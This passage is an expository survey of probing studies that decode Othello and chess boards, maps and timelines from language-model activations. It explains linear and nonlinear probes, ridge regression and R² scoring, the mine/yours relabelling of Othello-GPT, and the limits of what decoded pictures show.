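# Board positions, maps and timelines decoded from language models: what the pictures show about world models

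## The dispute over world models and how a probe becomes a picture

A language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next token in a sequence from the tokens before it. A token is a unit from a fixed list, usually a word or part of a word. These networks can write basic code and continue a board game with legal moves, but researchers disagree about how they do it. Some think the network stores surface statistics, regularities in which words or moves occur together, with no representation of what those words or moves are about. Others think it contains a world model, an internal representation of the thing or process that produced the data.

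Much of the argument over world models has relied on pictures. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) drew an Othello board from the internal activity of a network trained only on lists of moves. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) drew a world map and timelines from Meta's Llama-2 language models. Researchers set different standards for what counts as a world model. Li and colleagues mean an understandable model of the process behind the training sequences, which in Othello is essentially the current board. Gurnee and Tegmark count coordinates in space and time as ingredients of a world model, but say that these fall short of a full causal one.

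### The sceptical case before 2022

Both papers respond to an older argument. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent a speaker uses it to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. Text contains expressions but no intents, so on their argument it lacks the signal a learner would need, and more text does not supply it.

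In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at finding statistical patterns taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reuse replies that once followed similar-looking messages. When she says a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to send.

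In another example from the same paper, Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They agreed that the test is unfair and said that this was their point, because the training data leave out what running a program does. They granted that some code contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that these would give partial grounding to a learner whose developers had equipped it to recognise them.

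Bender and Koller's argument allows for considerable structure inside a network. They accepted that earlier studies had found grammatical relations and similarity of meaning in language models, but treated these as an incomplete reflection of meaning. A decoded Othello board therefore does not refute them directly, because the position can be worked out from the list of moves without pairing words with things. The pictures bear on a related claim, which Li and colleagues describe as a common theme among sceptics, that good predictions may rest on a long memorised list of correlations. Experimenters can test this by examining the network. Opinion in the field was divided in 2022, when about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed in a survey that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense (cited in the textbook *Agentic Large Language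 Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

### Chess and Othello as small worlds

Board games are convenient for testing the two views because anybody can write down the full state of a game, whereas nobody can do that for the world behind a newspaper article. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on chess games alone. They wrote each move as its starting square followed by its ending square, so e2e4 moves the piece on e2 to e4. Each square name is one token in a vocabulary of 77. The main network had the 12-layer design of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model, but started from random weights.

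The notation allows a test that needs no decoder. A tester feeds the network a game up to some point and adds one starting square, say f1. The network's top-ranked next token is its predicted ending square for the piece on f1. If that piece is a bishop and the output is g1, the output does not fit the board, because a bishop cannot move from f1 to g1. Toshniwal and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game and reached by a move sequence that did not occur in the training data. To test where the network places a piece now, rather than where it predicts the piece may go, they also trained versions with a letter for the piece type before some moves (15 percent of them at the largest training size). After a prompt that ends in N, the network should output the square of a knight.

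| Training games | Legal ending square, for the piece that moved next | Legal ending square, for another movable piece | Correct square for the piece type that moved next (versions with piece letters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% | 91.3% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% | 98.2% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% | 100.0% |

With enough training games, the networks tracked the pieces very well. The perfect score, however, relied on piece letters in the training data, which give a hint about the board that plain move lists lack. All these scores also measure only outputs. A network could in principle pick legal squares using many local rules of thumb, without any internal board. Li and colleagues started from the chess work, noted that it had not examined the form of any internal board, and chose Othello for their own study because its rules are simpler.

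Othello is played on an 8 by 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Play starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken line of one or more enemy discs, along a row, column or diagonal, lies between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips the enemy discs in every such line. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move.

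In the opening position, black has discs on D4 and E5 and white has discs on D5 and E4, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black can play C5, D6, E3 or F4. Playing C5 traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White can answer with C6, which traps the same disc diagonally between C6 and E4 and turns it white again. The move list is now C5, C6. The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but D5 is not in the list. A square is occupied if it is in the list or is one of the four centre squares, which are always full, but finding the colour of its disc generally requires replaying the game.

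### Activations and probes

Othello-GPT, the network of Li and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. It looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token in the move list, and eight layers process these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones, and a part that works on each position separately. After the last layer, a linear step turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next move.

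An activation is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to this list instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as the residual stream. If h₀ is the original token vector and F₁ is the computation of the first layer, then h₁ = h₀ + F₁(h₀), h₂ = h₁ + F₂(h₁), and so on. The stream at any depth is the sum of the token vector and everything the layers have added so far. In Othello-GPT, the activation at move 20 can depend on the first twenty moves but not on later ones.

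No single number in the stream has to represent anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space of vectors and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space, which means looking for weighted sums of the numbers.

A probe is a small decoder that researchers train to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted probes to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe trains, so the probe does not alter the activations it measures.

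For one square of the Othello board, a linear probe computes softmax(Wx), where x is the activation and W contains 512 weights for each of the labels black, white and empty. Multiplying W by x gives one score per label. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total, so scores of 2, 0 and −1 become about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Training adjusts W until the correct label gets a high probability on positions where the experimenter knows the answer.

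A nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer and computes softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂x)). W₂ forms a set of weighted sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₁ takes weighted sums of the results. This lets the probe compute functions that a single weighted sum can't. For example, if two inputs are each +1 or −1, a nonlinear probe with a few hidden units can detect whether they differ, while no weighted sum of the inputs classifies all four cases correctly.

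*Probing Classifiers*, a critical review by Belinkov (2021), describes a dispute over whether the extra power is welcome. Pimentel and colleagues argued for the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. Hewitt and Liang favoured simpler probes. They trained probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only memorise, and found that nonlinear probes scored almost as well on these as on the real labels, so high accuracy may be due more to the probe than to the network. Another argument for linear probes is that each layer of a transformer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so a later layer could also extract in one step whatever a linear probe can.

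Latitudes and dates are numbers rather than labels, and for these Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression. Put the activations for n place names in a table A, one row per name, and the true coordinates in a table Y with two columns. Ridge regression picks the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where ‖Y − AW‖² is the total squared error and λ‖W‖² is a penalty on large weights. The solution is W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY. With one input number a per name and one target y, it shrinks to w = Σay / (Σa² + λ). If Σay = 10 and Σa² = 5, the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 with λ = 5. The penalty matters because a Llama-2 activation has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, which is plenty of freedom to fit accidents in the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by cross-validation, that is, by checking candidate values on training names left out of the fit.

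### From probe to picture

To draw a board, an experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run a move list through the network and save the activation at the last move, at one chosen layer.
2. Pass that activation to 64 trained probes, one for each square.
3. For each square, keep the label with the highest probability.
4. Draw an 8 by 8 grid and colour each square according to its label.

Some of the boards in Li and colleagues also use colour to show how confident the probe was in each label.

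A map is made the same way, except for the last step. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name, such as Los Angeles or Caspian Sea, through the model and saved the activation at the last token of the name. Multiplying that activation by W gives a latitude and a longitude, which are the position of one dot. Repeating this for every name in the test set fills in the map. For a timeline, the probe outputs a single number, such as the year a historical figure died, which gives the dot's position along an axis.

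The experimenter supplies much of each picture, including the grid. The experimenter decides that there are 64 things to predict, trains the probe for C4 on the true contents of C4, and draws its output in row C, column 4. If the 64 outputs were drawn in a line in random order, the probes would be just as accurate, but nobody would see a board. The experimenter also chooses whether to label squares by disc colour (black/white/empty) or by owner relative to the player about to move (mine/yours/empty), and a probe may succeed with one scheme and fail with the other.

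To make the map, the experimenter fits W using thousands of true coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark describe the risk that the layout of the countries comes from these labels and not from the model. If the model held no geography beyond a separate marker for each country, a probe could still assign each marker the latitude and longitude of that country's centre, and the dots would land in roughly the right places. Belinkov adds that all probing requires the experimenter to name the property in advance, so the method favours properties that people already expect to matter.

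### Scoring a probe

The value of the pictures depends on how well the probe does on new games and names, for which the experimenter does not give it the answers. A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples, so researchers hold some data back for testing. Li and colleagues trained their probes on a random 80 percent of the pairs of activations and square contents and reported errors on the other 20 percent. This split can put neighbouring positions from one game on both sides, which makes the test somewhat easier than one on entirely new games. Every dot on Gurnee and Tegmark's map represents a name from the test set.

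The usual score for labels is accuracy, the share that the probe gets right. A probe that labels 60 of 64 squares correctly has an accuracy of 93.75 percent and an error rate of 6.25 percent. Such figures need a baseline, such as a decoder that always answers "empty", which is wrong on 52.95 percent of squares in the data of Li and colleagues. A footnote in their paper gives this decoder's error rate as 47 percent, but that must be its accuracy, because a board that starts with four discs and gains one per move is a little under half empty on average.

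For numbers, the score is R², the share of the variance that the decoder predicts:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. Suppose that three cities lie at latitudes 10, 30 and 50 and a probe outputs 14, 28 and 46. The squared errors add up to 16 + 4 + 16 = 36. Guessing the mean, 30, every time gives 400 + 0 + 400 = 800. R² is 1 − 36/800, or 0.955. A perfect decoder scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a decoder that does worse than the mean scores below 0.

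A probe can have a high R² and still make large errors in location. If the latitudes in a data set have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an R² of 0.9 leaves a typical error of 25 × √0.1, or about 8 degrees, which is nearly 900 kilometres. Errors of that size leave continents recognisable but are too large to distinguish Paris from Barcelona.

### Four questions for a picture

A decoded board or map may be evidence about whether the information is present, whether the model computed it, whether the model uses it, and whether it is consistent across situations. These four questions are easy to confuse.

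A probe's accuracy on held-out data is evidence of whether the information is present in the model, and of little else. Van Duijn and colleagues class it as representational evidence, which they distinguish from behavioural evidence about outputs and mechanistic evidence about causes.

A probe's high score doesn't by itself show that the model computed the information, because some of it may be available without any training. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers still cut the probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with simpler baselines. Belinkov lists several: always guessing the most common label, probing a network with random weights, and probing static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. The floor is the score that simple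 features of the input already reach, and the headroom is the gap between the floor and the best possible score. Only a score above the floor can count in favour of the trained model.

It is harder to show that the network uses the information a probe decodes, because the probe is trained separately and may pick up something that plays no part in the network's predictions. Early results were mixed, according to Belinkov. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, and the model improved on sentences that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from activations and found that the predictions did not always depend on properties that were easy to decode. To settle a given case, researchers need an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as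 predicted.

A network can meet every other requirement and still fail on consistency. It might represent the whole board correctly in ordinary games but only parts of it in strange ones, and an average over test positions would hide the difference. The chess networks of Toshniwal and colleagues chose a legal ending square 97.7 percent of the time for the piece that the player moved next and 91.9 percent of the time for other pieces, which in real games often had no sensible move. Researchers test for consistency by putting a model in situations that its training data rarely cover and checking whether a single board or map can account for all of its outputs.

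## Game boards decoded from models trained on move lists

### Training Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained two main versions of Othello-GPT on different sets of games. Both started from random weights, so nothing in them initially marked C4 as a neighbour of B4. For the championship version, the researchers pooled 7,605 and 132,921 games from two online collections of tournament play and trained on 80 percent of them. For the synthetic version, they generated 20 million games of legal but otherwise random moves. Unlike tournament moves, these aren't chosen to win, so predicting them mostly means working out which moves are legal.

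Li and colleagues then checked whether each network's top-ranked next move was legal at every step of games it had not seen. The synthetic version's top move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, or about once in 170 full games. The championship version's was illegal 5.17 percent of the time, or roughly three times per game. For an untrained network with the same design, the figure was 93.29 percent.

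A network could score well by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues made another training set of 20 million random games, leaving out every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removes a quarter of the tree of possible games. A network trained on this set still made illegal top predictions only 0.02 percent of the time, on sequences absent from its training data. The researchers acknowledge that some boards that follow C5 can also arise from other openings, but the network sees only moves, so it could not have looked those boards up. The result rules out recall of whole games, but the network could still be using rules of thumb that work after any opening. To investigate this possibility, Li and colleagues examined the network's activations.

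### Decoding the colours of the discs

They trained a separate set of probes for each layer to label each square black, white or empty. The table gives the share of squares the probes got wrong.

| After layer | Linear, synthetic | Linear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic | Nonlinear, championship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9% | 24.2% | 11.3% | 12.8% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 23.8% | 7.5% | 10.3% |
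| 3 | 20.4% | 23.7% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 23.6% | 3.4% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 2.4% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 21.6% | 23.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |
| 7 | 22.2% | 23.8% | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 23.1% | 24.3% | 4.6% | 12.4% |

The best linear probe got about 13 of the 64 squares wrong, and the best nonlinear probe about one. On average, a little over half of the squares hold a disc, so a decoder that correctly identified every full square but guessed each disc's colour at random would get about 17 of the 64 wrong. The linear probes therefore recovered little about colour, which is the hard part of decoding the board.

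The nonlinear probes recovered the colours, and they improved as Li and colleagues gave them more hidden units. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had kept their contents for some moves, and less accurate on squares that had just changed or had not changed for a long time. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network updates its board with a delay and later loses some of that information.

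To check that the nonlinear probes were not computing the board themselves, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on activations from an untrained network. There, the nonlinear probes did barely better than linear ones, so a probe's hidden layer could not build a board from just any activations. They concluded that the trained network represents the board in a form that is nonlinear "in an essential way". But their control did not rule out that the trained network might represent some simpler quantity linearly, from which a nonlinear probe could compute the colours in one more step.

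### Changing the labels to mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained new linear probes on the synthetic Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had released, without changing the model's weights. They labelled each square mine, yours or empty, relative to the player about to move. On 1,000 test games, the best linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly. With black/white/empty labels, linear probes reached 75.0 percent and nonlinear probes 98.7 percent.

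The two sets of labels change very differently as a game goes on. The table shows both labels for two squares during the opening C5, C6, in which each player in turn flips the disc on D5.

| Position | Player about to move | C5 by colour | C5 by owner | D5 by colour | D5 by owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | Empty | Empty | White | Yours |
| After C5 | White | Black | Yours | Black | Yours |
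| After C6 | Black | Black | Mine | White | Yours |

The owner label depends on whose turn it is, so the label for the disc on C5 switches between "mine" and "yours" each turn, even though the disc keeps its colour after it is placed. The disc on D5 is labelled "yours" throughout, although it changes colour twice.

Suppose the network has one direction for a given square, and the activation's position along it, a, is +1 when the disc there belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is, and let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then a = c × t, so a switches sign every move while the disc stays black. A linear probe for colour must multiply a by a fixed weight w. The weight with the smallest squared error is Σac / Σa², and because ac = c²t = t, the numerator is the sum of t over the training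 positions. Each player is to move in about half of those positions, so the sum and the weight are both close to zero. The probe therefore fails to detect the disc's colour, even though the network has marked its owner perfectly.

Giving the linear probe t as a second input doesn't help. Its score is then w₁a + w₂t + b. For a black disc, a and t are either both +1 or both −1, while for a white disc they have opposite signs, which can also happen in two ways. For each color, the scores in the two cases add up to 2b. A probe that gave black discs positive scores and white discs negative ones would therefore need 2b to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A nonlinear probe with two hidden units can separate the colors by computing ReLU(a + t) + ReLU(−a − t), which is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

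In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, a blog post about the same discovery, Nanda guessed that the original nonlinear probes had learned a calculation of this kind. As a direct check, Nanda also trained one linear probe only on positions with black to move and another only on positions with white to move. Within each set t is constant, so colour and owner carry the same information. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their directions were nearly opposite. Each probe also worked fairly well on the other player's positions once Nanda swapped its outputs, though less well in the corners.

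Owner labels also suit Othello-GPT's task, which is to predict moves for both sides. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players if the colours are swapped, so a network that represents owners can apply one set of calculations on every turn. Even specialists had disagreed about whether the representation was linear. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello studies, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

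The same activations therefore produce 16 wrong squares per board or one wrong square in every four boards, depending on the labels used to train the probe. A poor picture is weak evidence that a network lacks the information, because the experimenter may have chosen categories that do not match the network's. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also doubt that linearity is a property of the network alone. In their example, a network that computes gravity has a neuron whose value equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it represents squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly.

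An experimenter who tries enough ways of labelling the board will find one that gives a good picture by luck. This is not a serious worry for the Othello result, because the new labels differ from the old ones only in taking account of whose turn it is, and the probes did well on new games. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's predicted moves by adding the probes' directions to its activations.

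*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, by Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), confirmed the effect on a separately trained eight-layer network. Linear probes for colour were about 75 percent accurate at every layer. For owner labels, accuracy rose from 90.8 percent after the first layer to 98.3 percent after the fourth and 99.5 percent after the sixth. The researchers also trained much smaller networks, including one with a single layer and a single attention head that predicted legal moves about 95 percent of the time. Probes read the board from one-layer networks about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network. But when the researchers edited the board in a one-layer network, its predictions did not change to match, so a network can evidently contain a mostly correct linear board without relying on it.

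Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes on Othello-GPT to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Few squares flip on any one move, so a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "not flipped". They therefore used the F1 score, which balances the share of real flips that the probe finds against the share of its reported flips that are real. The probes scored 97 percent. Their probes for the full board were less accurate near the end of games. The researchers could not tell whether the network stops computing the full board because it has easier ways to find the few remaining legal moves, or relies on those because it computes the board poorly.

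*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy of the board. The researchers trained linear owner probes on the activations after layer 5, and the probes got 99.4 percent of squares right on 10,000 test games. They then removed the probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes scored 33 percent, the rate for random guessing among three labels. They should have found a second linear copy if one existed in other directions, but the experiment can't rule out a nonlinear copy.

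### Chess boards from human games

Probes decoded the board much less accurately from the championship network than from the synthetic one. Even nonlinear probes got at least 9.4 percent of squares wrong, about six per board. One explanation is that people choose moves for strategic reasons, which makes the rules harder to infer. Another is that about 140,000 games are too few. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested the second explanation by switching to chess, where human games are plentiful.

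Karvonen trained networks with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the championship set. The networks read standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, with a vocabulary of 32 characters. This notation names the piece and the square it lands on, but usually not the square it comes from. The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time and the 16-layer network 99.8 percent. The larger network won 64 percent of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, which is roughly as strong as a club player. In a random sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

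A chess square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either of two colours, so each probe sorted squares into 13 categories. Following Nanda and colleagues, Karvonen trained one set of linear probes for white's moves and another for black's. On 10,000 new games, the best probes correctly classified 99.1 percent of squares in the 8-layer network and 99.6 percent in the 16-layer one, compared with about 75 percent in untrained networks. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 of the smaller network and layer 12 of the larger one, so the larger network used twice as many layers to compute a slightly more accurate board. Karvonen had expected a network to compute the board as early as possible to leave more layers for choosing a move.

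Karvonen also drew the boards differently, using heat maps that each show the probability the probe assigns to one kind of piece on all 64 squares. In the map for the black king, for example, the squares on white's side of the board have very low values. Unlike a board that gives only the most probable label for each square, a heat map shows where the probe is uncertain.

The chess results show that a network trained on human games, without millions of random ones, can develop a board representation that a linear probe decodes accurately. Comparing them with the Othello results doesn't isolate the effect of the number of games, because Karvonen changed the game and the notation too. Chess is also less demanding in one respect because, as Nanda points out, pieces never change colour and a network can often locate a piece by looking up the last move that mentions it. In Othello, one move can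 flip distant discs whose squares don't appear in any recent move.

Human games contain information that random games lack, including how good the players are. Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell players with an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was 90.5 percent accurate on the 16-layer network and about 69 percent accurate on an untrained one. The text of the games doesn't include ratings, but estimating player strength helps a network predict human moves, because weak and strong players move differently. Accuracy in decoding the board peaked before the last layers, while accuracy in decoding skill peaked at the last one. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and possible moves while it estimates skill, and that the estimate then affects which move it selects.

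### Seven language models compared without board labels

All the boards so far come from probes trained on correct answers. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue that such probes can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven existing language-model designs on Othello moves: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained two versions of each, one from scratch and one that had already been trained on ordinary text.

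With the full synthetic data, every version's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When a model had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent. Prior training on text often made the error rate higher. With 2,000 synthetic games, for example, GPT-2's error rate was 49.2 percent when it started from scratch and 74.4 percent when it started from its language-trained weights.

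Yuan and Søgaard then compared the models' activations using a method from machine translation. They ran the same games through two models and looked for a linear map that turns one model's last-layer activations into the other's. The supervised version of the method uses pairs of activations from the same step of the same game. The unsupervised version has no such pairs, so it trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish mapped activations of the first model from real activations of the second, and trains the map to make them harder to distinguish. It then pairs activations that are close together after mapping and uses these pairs to refine the map.

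The score is the cosine similarity between the mapped activations and their targets, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Yuan and Søgaard tested seven pairs of models, and unsupervised scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.97 on synthetic games and from 0.76 to 0.96 on championship games. They conclude that models with different designs learn similar features, and consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than earlier probes provided.

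High alignment scores between models may not show that they represent the board in the same way. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games each. On synthetic games, such models' top predictions were still illegal more than a quarter of the time, so they did not share an accurate command of the rules. For BART and Mistral on synthetic games, the unsupervised method scored 0.97 and the supervised one 0.79, although the supervised method had more information. A high score may therefore not mean that the map matched the right positions. Two models could also have similar activations because both track the move number or the most recent moves, and the method does not separate these from the contents of the board. The paper's abstract reports up to 99 percent accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a model can identify the right board positions without labelled examples.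 But the reported alignment scores reach only 97 percent, and they measure how closely models match one another rather than the board.

Yuan and Søgaard have some evidence about the layout of the squares. In example positions from two of the best models, they took the top predicted move and found the other square with the most similar vector. It was a neighbouring square both times.

### One network with several rule sets

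If a decoded board reflects the rules of the game as well as the list of moves, the same moves should give different boards under different rules. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) built variants of Othello to study this in *MetaOthello*. They use "world model" to mean an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data, which for a game is the board.

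In a variant called NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, so the game is the same as the classic one until a player traps three or more discs in a row. In DelFlank, a player may move next to any disc of their own, and trapped discs are removed from the board instead of flipped. Iago has the classic rules, but its tokens are scrambled, so each stands for a different square than in the classic game.

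Chawla and colleagues trained networks of Othello-GPT's size, each on one game or on an equal mixture of two. All of them predicted legal moves almost as well as possible, and linear probes could decode whether each square was mine, yours or empty in every game. To test whether a mixed network represents the two games' boards separately or reuses one representation, the researchers trained probes for each game on the same network. They measured the cosine similarity between matching probe directions, such as the two for "C3 is mine", then rotated one set of directions to fit the other as closely as possible and measured again.

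| Classic Othello compared with | Similarity before rotation | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | About 0.95 | Up to 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | About 0.03 | 0.98 |

A rotation in 512 dimensions has so much freedom that even shuffled probe directions reach about 0.68 after it. The baseline for the rotated scores is therefore 0.68 rather than zero, and the result for Iago is still striking against it. No token means the same thing in both games, and the network's directions for the two games appear unrelated, yet they are arranged in nearly the same way. Chawla and colleagues also found a single rotation that works on whole activations. When they fed the network a classic game and applied this rotation at any layer but the last, the network predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly.

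The mixed networks distinguish between the games. In the network for the classic game and NoMidFlip, the directions for the two games differed most on the squares where their rules most often lead to different contents. By layer 8, the chance that a square's contents would differ between the games accounted for 95 percent of the variance in how far its directions differed. The directions for "empty" were almost the same, because neither game ever empties a square. The network seems to use one shared board where possible and add detail where the rules lead to different contents. A small mechanism in the middle layers then influences which game's rules the network applies.

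The mixture with DelFlank behaved differently. Very few DelFlank games remain legal as classic games for long, so a long sequence that is legal in both is almost certainly a classic game. On such sequences, probes for the classic board were about 99 percent accurate at layer 5, while probes for the DelFlank board were only about 67 percent accurate. The network had largely dropped the less likely board. A probe that works very well on ordinary games can therefore fail on unusual ones, and it may fail because the network has inferred a different game, not because it cannot represent the board. Chawla and colleagues tested only one network size and equal mixtures of two games, and do not know whether their findings hold for larger models and messier data.

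### Whether the squares have a layout

The usual board probe consists of 192 separate directions, three for each of the 64 squares, and its design does not specify that C4 and C5 are neighbours. Li and colleagues looked for the board's layout in the probes themselves. They reduced each square's weight vector to three dimensions, plotted it as a dot and drew lines between neighbouring squares. For the trained networks, the dots roughly formed a grid. But probes on an untrained network also produced a jumbled grid, so the plot alone could not show how much of the layout came from training.

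*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, by Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), returned to the question with a probe that has to build its 192 answers from shared parts. A tensor product representation, a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, describes a structure as a set of roles and the things that fill them. In Othello the squares are the roles and the labels mine, yours and empty are the fillers. Each square s has a vector r and each label c has a vector f. The board is a single matrix, the sum over all squares of r multiplied by the f of whatever is on that square:

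B = Σ rₛ fᵀ

We can check whether square s has label c by computing rₛᵀ B f, where rₛ is the square's vector and f is the label's vector. Suppose a board has two squares with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the labels "mine" and "yours" also have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first square is mine and the second is yours, B has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. For the first square, the result is 1 for "mine" and 0 for "yours".

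The probe learns the vectors for squares and labels, and a linear map that turns an activation into B. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per label, it reached 99 percent accuracy on the activations after layer 7, using 57.5 percent as many parameters as the ordinary linear probes. To check whether the ordinary directions were just easy to compress, Lee and colleagues applied a standard compression method that ignores squares and labels. With the same number of parameters, it reached only 85 percent accuracy. The split into squares and labels therefore matches something about how the 192 directions are related. Multiplying the learned parts together gave directions close to those of separately trained linear probes.

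The learned square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60 percent of these were its neighbours on the board. Most of the others were in the same row, column or diagonal. The number of rows and columns between two squares predicted the similarity of their vectors with an R² of 0.54.

Some of this could come from the boards rather than the network, because neighbouring squares in real games tend to have related contents. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on made-up activations. They assigned a random vector to each combination of square and label, then added up the 64 vectors for each real board. This probe was as accurate as the one trained on Othello-GPT, and its square vectors gave an R² of 0.24. On boards with random contents, where neighbours are unrelated,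 R² fell to 0.03. Game statistics can produce a partial map of the board without a trained network, but the map in Othello-GPT's activations is noticeably more complete.

This is better evidence of a spatial layout than the coloured grid, because the experimenters gave the probe no information about which squares are adjacent. They did specify 64 squares and three labels, and Lee and colleagues say that such a probe requires knowing in advance what structure to look for. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself computes tensor products or keeps separate spaces for squares and owners.

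## Maps and timelines decoded from language models

An Othello network can work out the board from the moves in its input, so a decoded board is evidence about the network's ability to track a changing position. A decoded map is instead evidence about stored knowledge, because the latitude of Los Angeles doesn't follow from the words "Los Angeles". A language model that represents the latitude must have learned it from its training text and stored it in its weights.

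### Six sets of names

Gurnee and Tegmark collected three sets of place names and three sets of dated items. For world places, they searched DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, for towns, natural features and structures whose articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020. They used page views as a rough guide to whether a language model's training text would have covered a place. The United States set adds counties, colleges and postcodes. The New York City set comes from the city government's list of schools, places of worship, stations and other sites. The first dated set contains historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most 350 from each decade. The second contains songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the third contains *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

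The way Gurnee and Tegmark prepared their data affects what information a probe can use. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset originally ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Because the probe reads the activation at the last token, they rewrote these names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". This keeps the state off the last token, but attention can still carry it there from earlier in the name. They also put all the works of one creator on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a probe could not date a test song from its singer's other songs in the training set. The places in the world dataset come only from English Wikipedia and lean towards English-speaking countries, with unusually many British railway stations.

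### Scores by dataset, model size and layer

Gurnee and Tegmark fitted a separate linear probe to each layer of the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives R² on test names at 60 percent of each model's depth.

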